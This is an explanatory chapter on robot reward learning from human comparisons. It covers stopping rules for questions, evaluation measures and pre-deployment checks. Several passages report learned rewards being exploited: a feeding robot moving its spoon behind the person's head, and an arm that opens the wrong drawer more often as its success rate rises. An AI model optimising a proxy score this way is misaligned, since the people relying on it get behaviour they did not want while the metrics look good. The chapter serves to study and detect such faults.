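Suppose the coffee comparison is the only question available, and the robot asks it only when the expected gain is more than 0.25 bits. The expected gain is 0.315 bits the first time, so the robot asks. Whichever motion the person picks, the expected gain from asking again is only 0.205 bits, so the robot stops. If the person picked A, the robot stops with the careful candidate at a probability of just 59%. A robot that can ask only useless questions would stop immediately, without having learned anything.

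Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal if and only if even the best question has a negative value, meaning that the burden of asking it outweighs the information it is expected to provide. Because answers overlap in what they convey, a later answer adds no more on average than it would have added if the robot had heard it first. So if every question already has a negative value, asking a longer series must lose even more. Asking a question with a value of zero or more does no harm on average.

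The proof assumes that the choice model is right, that the cost of a question doesn't fall later, and that the program finds the best question. It also compares stopping only with a series of questions fixed in advance, and a robot that decides as it goes can sometimes do slightly better. Suppose each answer costs 0.206 bits. After one answer, a second question would be worth 0.205 bits, so by the theorem the robot should stop. But if it asked again and heard the opposite answer, a third question would be worth 0.216 bits. By asking a second question, and a third only if the first two answers conflict, the robot would gain 0.271 bits on average at an average cost of 0.269. The net gain is only about 0.002 bits, so the theorem is still a very good rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that stopping is the best choice.

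### Setting the cost

Few designers could say how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used simulations of 100 people to choose a single cost for every question. For each simulated person, they found the cost that would have ended the questions once the accuracy of the learned weights had barely changed over three questions, then averaged those costs. With 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. They didn't test the rule on real people, who all answered a fixed number of questions.

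The designer could instead measure a question's value by how much it improves the robot's behaviour. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using this measure to decide when to stop. The threshold for asking another question is then in the same units as the reward, which may make it easier to judge if the reward is, say, seconds saved.

However, this rule can stop too early. With only the two original routes past the laptop, the first coffee question raises the expected reward by 0.51. After the answer A, asking once more adds nothing, because another A would confirm the wide route and a B would leave the two routes tied. Yet two more questions would add 0.11, because two B answers in a row would make the robot switch routes. A program that uses this rule should look more than one question ahead.

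Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues (2020), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, gave each person an annoyance budget. Their formula comes from a 2004 doctoral thesis:

burden = Σ (effort of each question) × 0.95^(number of questions asked since)

annoyance = (10 − w) + (1 − α^burden) / (1 − α), with α = 1.26 − 0.05w

Here w is the person's willingness to answer, from 0 to 10. Suppose every question has an effort of 1 and the budget is 12. Someone with a willingness of 2 reaches 11.3 after three questions, and a fourth would take them to 12.6, so the robot stops at three. Someone with a willingness of 8 is at 4.5 after three questions and can never get past 8.8, so the robot could keep asking forever, which is hardly realistic. The model also counts later questions instead of minutes, so in the model ten questions in an hour annoy a person exactly as much as ten in a month.

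In a simulated office, the robot learned when workers wanted jobs done, such as emptying a bin or opening a window. When it chose each question based on the previous answers, it typically needed three to six questions per person. Choosing the questions all at once or at random took seven to eleven and gave less accurate estimates. The workers were also simulated, so the study didn't test whether the formula matches real annoyance. A later framework by Gucsi, Tuyen and colleagues (2025), *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, models frustration from the person's recent interactions with the robot.

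I would ask people how many questions they are willing to answer, and let them stop earlier or continue. Their sense that the robot is ready is also useful, as long as its questions show them what it has learned.

### Why a confident robot can still be wrong

The stopping rule can't detect a missing feature or an overly simple reward model, because the information gain falls towards zero even when the robot has only found the best of a bad set of candidates.

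In simulations reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model levelled off with more than 10% of its preference predictions still wrong, even under the best rule for choosing questions, while a Gaussian process kept improving. With a flexible enough reward model, the best rule took about 413 questions to reach an error of 10%, compared with 563 for information gain and 958 for random questions.

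### What each measure can miss

In a simulation, researchers know the true weights and can calculate how closely the learned ones match them:

similarity = (w_learned · w_true) / (‖w_learned‖ ‖w_true‖)

This equals 1 when the two lists agree on the relative importance of every feature. Researchers can also calculate the reward loss by using the true weights to score the trajectory the robot would choose.

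The two measures can give conflicting results. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a robot that trades path length against sudden changes in motion. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the table compares two estimates of them on trips to two goals.

| Estimated weights | Similarity | Reward loss, first goal | Reward loss, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
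| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The estimates are equally similar to the true weights, but the second loses more than six times as much reward on the way to the first goal and none on the way to the second. This can happen because the planned path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small change can send the robot around the other side of an obstacle, while a large one may leave its path unchanged. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any similarity below 1, the reward loss can be arbitrarily large, and that a good result in one scene guarantees nothing about another.

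They then checked how common the problem is in navigation, driving and serving drinks. The correlation between similarity and the reward the robot earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The reward in one scene predicted the reward in another fairly well for serving drinks (0.80), but weakly for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48). They used random weights as the estimates, so these figures don't measure how often a real learning method would go wrong.

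Nobody knows a homeowner's true weights, so neither measure is available in a home. The robot can instead hold back some of the person's answers and check whether the learned reward predicts them. A precise estimate takes many answers. If the reward predicts 17 out of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The score also depends on which pairs are held back. A robot will do well on pairs where everyone would give the same answer, and no robot can reliably predict choices that the person wouldn't repeat.

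Playing back the learned behaviour comes closer to testing what the person cares about. It can reveal a strange motion that appeared in none of the comparisons, but only if the fault is visible and occurs in the scene being tested during the test. Someone would have to watch about 300 runs without seeing a fault to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
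|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true weights | Known weights, so simulation only | Small errors that change the robot's path |
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Answers held back from learning | Behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons |
| Reward loss | A known true reward and a planner | Poor behaviour in other scenes |
| Playback | A person to watch | Rare or hidden faults |
| Tests in new situations | Varied scenes and a way to judge the results | Situations that nobody thought to include |

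### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that accuracy on comparisons can be a badly misleading measure of a learned reward. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, using a program that answered according to the true reward. They then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. The table compares the results with those of a robot trained on the true reward.

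| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the person's mouth, but sometimes continued past it to behind their head. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further in that direction brought it closer to the mouth. The network had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Both rules ranked the training examples in almost the same order, and the test comparisons came from the same kind of examples, so testing couldn't reveal the mistake. But a robot that maximises a reward searches for whatever scores highest, and this search took the spoon to positions the comparisons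 had never covered.

The learned rewards were higher for the bad behaviour than for the good behaviour in all three tasks, so poor training of the robot didn't cause the failures. Irrelevant inputs added to the problem. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, partly because high speed happened to coincide with high reward in the examples. Mistakes in the answers also did harm that didn't show up in the accuracy figures, and one network with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. When the feeding network had no input about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, although a robot with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

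Later work has confirmed the problem and made it easier to test for. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on camera images to prefer pulling the larger cube. It ranked every familiar pair correctly, but only 5% of pairs after the researchers swapped the cubes' colours. The network had evidently learned the colour, which an ordinary test with the colours unchanged would not have revealed.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show mathematically that a low enough test error guarantees a low loss of reward. At any fixed level of error, however, the loss can still be high, mainly because training moves the robot away from the situations in the test data. They also show that similar problems remain even when the robot is penalised for straying from familiar behaviour. When Tien and colleagues tried one such penalty, the robot's performance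 got worse.

A learned reward can also work for the robot that trained alongside it but fail when reused to train a new robot from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Anyone who plans to keep a reward after replacing the robot's software should therefore try retraining with it first.

### Faults that grow while success improves

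In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault that is harder to spot than a spinning arm. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from ROBOMETER, the general reward model by Liang and colleagues. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the arm trained on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

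The fault also appeared on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training with ROBOMETER's scores and 10% after training with the true signal. The success rate improved, so it would not have revealed the fault on its own.

The reward model had also passed a standard accuracy test. It scored successful attempts higher than failed ones 85% of the time, but in most of the failed attempts little happened. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer in the failed attempt, the model scored the successful one higher only 54% of the time.

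Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for gentle training:

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × average of exp(score / T)

Training changes the robot less when T is larger. When T is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together, so both became more common and the other outcomes, taken together, became less common.

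This leads to a test that people can run before training. They record the untrained robot's attempts, label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores of the three groups. The test predicted correctly in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label the videos by hand. The researchers also found a fix for robots that train in simulation. The program puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting place, redraws the images and scores those instead, so the robot gets no reward for opening the wrong drawer.

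### Learning about danger without causing it

A robot needs evidence about bad behaviour, but it shouldn't pour coffee on a laptop to get it. If every motion it shows the owner keeps the cup at least ten centimetres from the laptop, the owner's answers contain no direct evidence about how bad a collision would be.

General reward models have the same gap on a larger scale. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three of them with human judgments of real robot videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instruction said to avoid, and all three models gave it high scores. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes because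 failures are costly to collect and researchers often filter them out.

Other tests also show that reward models can miss failures. *FLORA* (2026) presents a reward model that detected 53.3% of the moments when a robot was failing, while the models compared with it detected at most 11.7%. The paper also warns that a model may pass a common test, putting the frames of successful videos in order, without being able to detect failure. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini rarely raised false alarms but missed many failed or clumsy attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops before the stain is gone. A score based on movement or elapsed time would still rise, so the paper's benchmark contains 1,117 real videos that include failures and retries.

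Tian and colleagues then gave one of their three models, which used GPT-5, examples of failure before it scored new videos. Written descriptions hardly helped, but adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and using tools, the examples also had to include a score for each moment of the failed attempt, which improved accuracy by about 10%.

Missing information about force, touch and sound can't fully explain why the models overrate attempts, because the people judged the attempts well without sensing force or touch either. Adding an uncertainty estimate to the model's output would help, but a developer who has only good examples still can't measure how often the model rates bad ones as good.

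Recorded failures are the best place to start, since robots already drop things and bump into them during ordinary testing, and keeping the recordings puts nobody at further risk. They show how real robots fail, which altered copies of successful videos do not. But they come from particular robots and rooms, and the most dangerous failures should be rare. Simulation can produce those failures in many variations. However, it is weak on physical detail, such as how a liquid spills or a cloth tears, and people may be more forgiving of a simulated crash. Tian and colleagues recommend using real failures to improve the simulator and adding simulated failures to the recordings.

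Some rules don't need to be learned. An engineer can cap the arm's speed and force near people, regardless of the learned reward. This leaves comparisons for matters of taste, such as how far the arm should stay from the laptop once collisions are ruled out.

### Checks before deployment

It helps to set the pass marks before seeing any results. If the robot fails a check, the designer should look for a missing feature, a wrong model of how people choose, or a gap in the examples before having the robot ask more questions.

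1. **Predict answers the robot hasn't used.** Include close choices and new scenes, and compare the score with how often the person repeats their own answers.
2. **Break the coincidences.** Change the colours, move the laptop to the other side of the table and reverse the direction of approach. The preferred motion should change only if something the person cares about has changed.
3. **Score known failures.** Use recordings and simulations of spills, near misses, unfinished jobs and actions on the wrong object. Compare each type with the successes separately, because an overall average can hide the worst type.
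4. **Maximise the reward in simulation.** Watch the highest-scoring behaviour, especially if it looks unlike anything in the comparisons. If the robot learns by practice, train it from scratch more than once.
5. **Try scenes that played no part in the teaching.** Count every kind of failure before and after training, as well as the success rate.
6. **Show the person the results.** Play whole motions from several angles, including some in which the robot had to give up one thing they value for another.
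7. **Run the real robot under fixed limits.** Begin slowly with an empty cup, and keep someone within reach of the stop button.
8. **Extend its freedom gradually.** Record every failure and correction, add them to the third check, and repeat the whole sequence whenever the reward, the robot or its surroundings change substantially.
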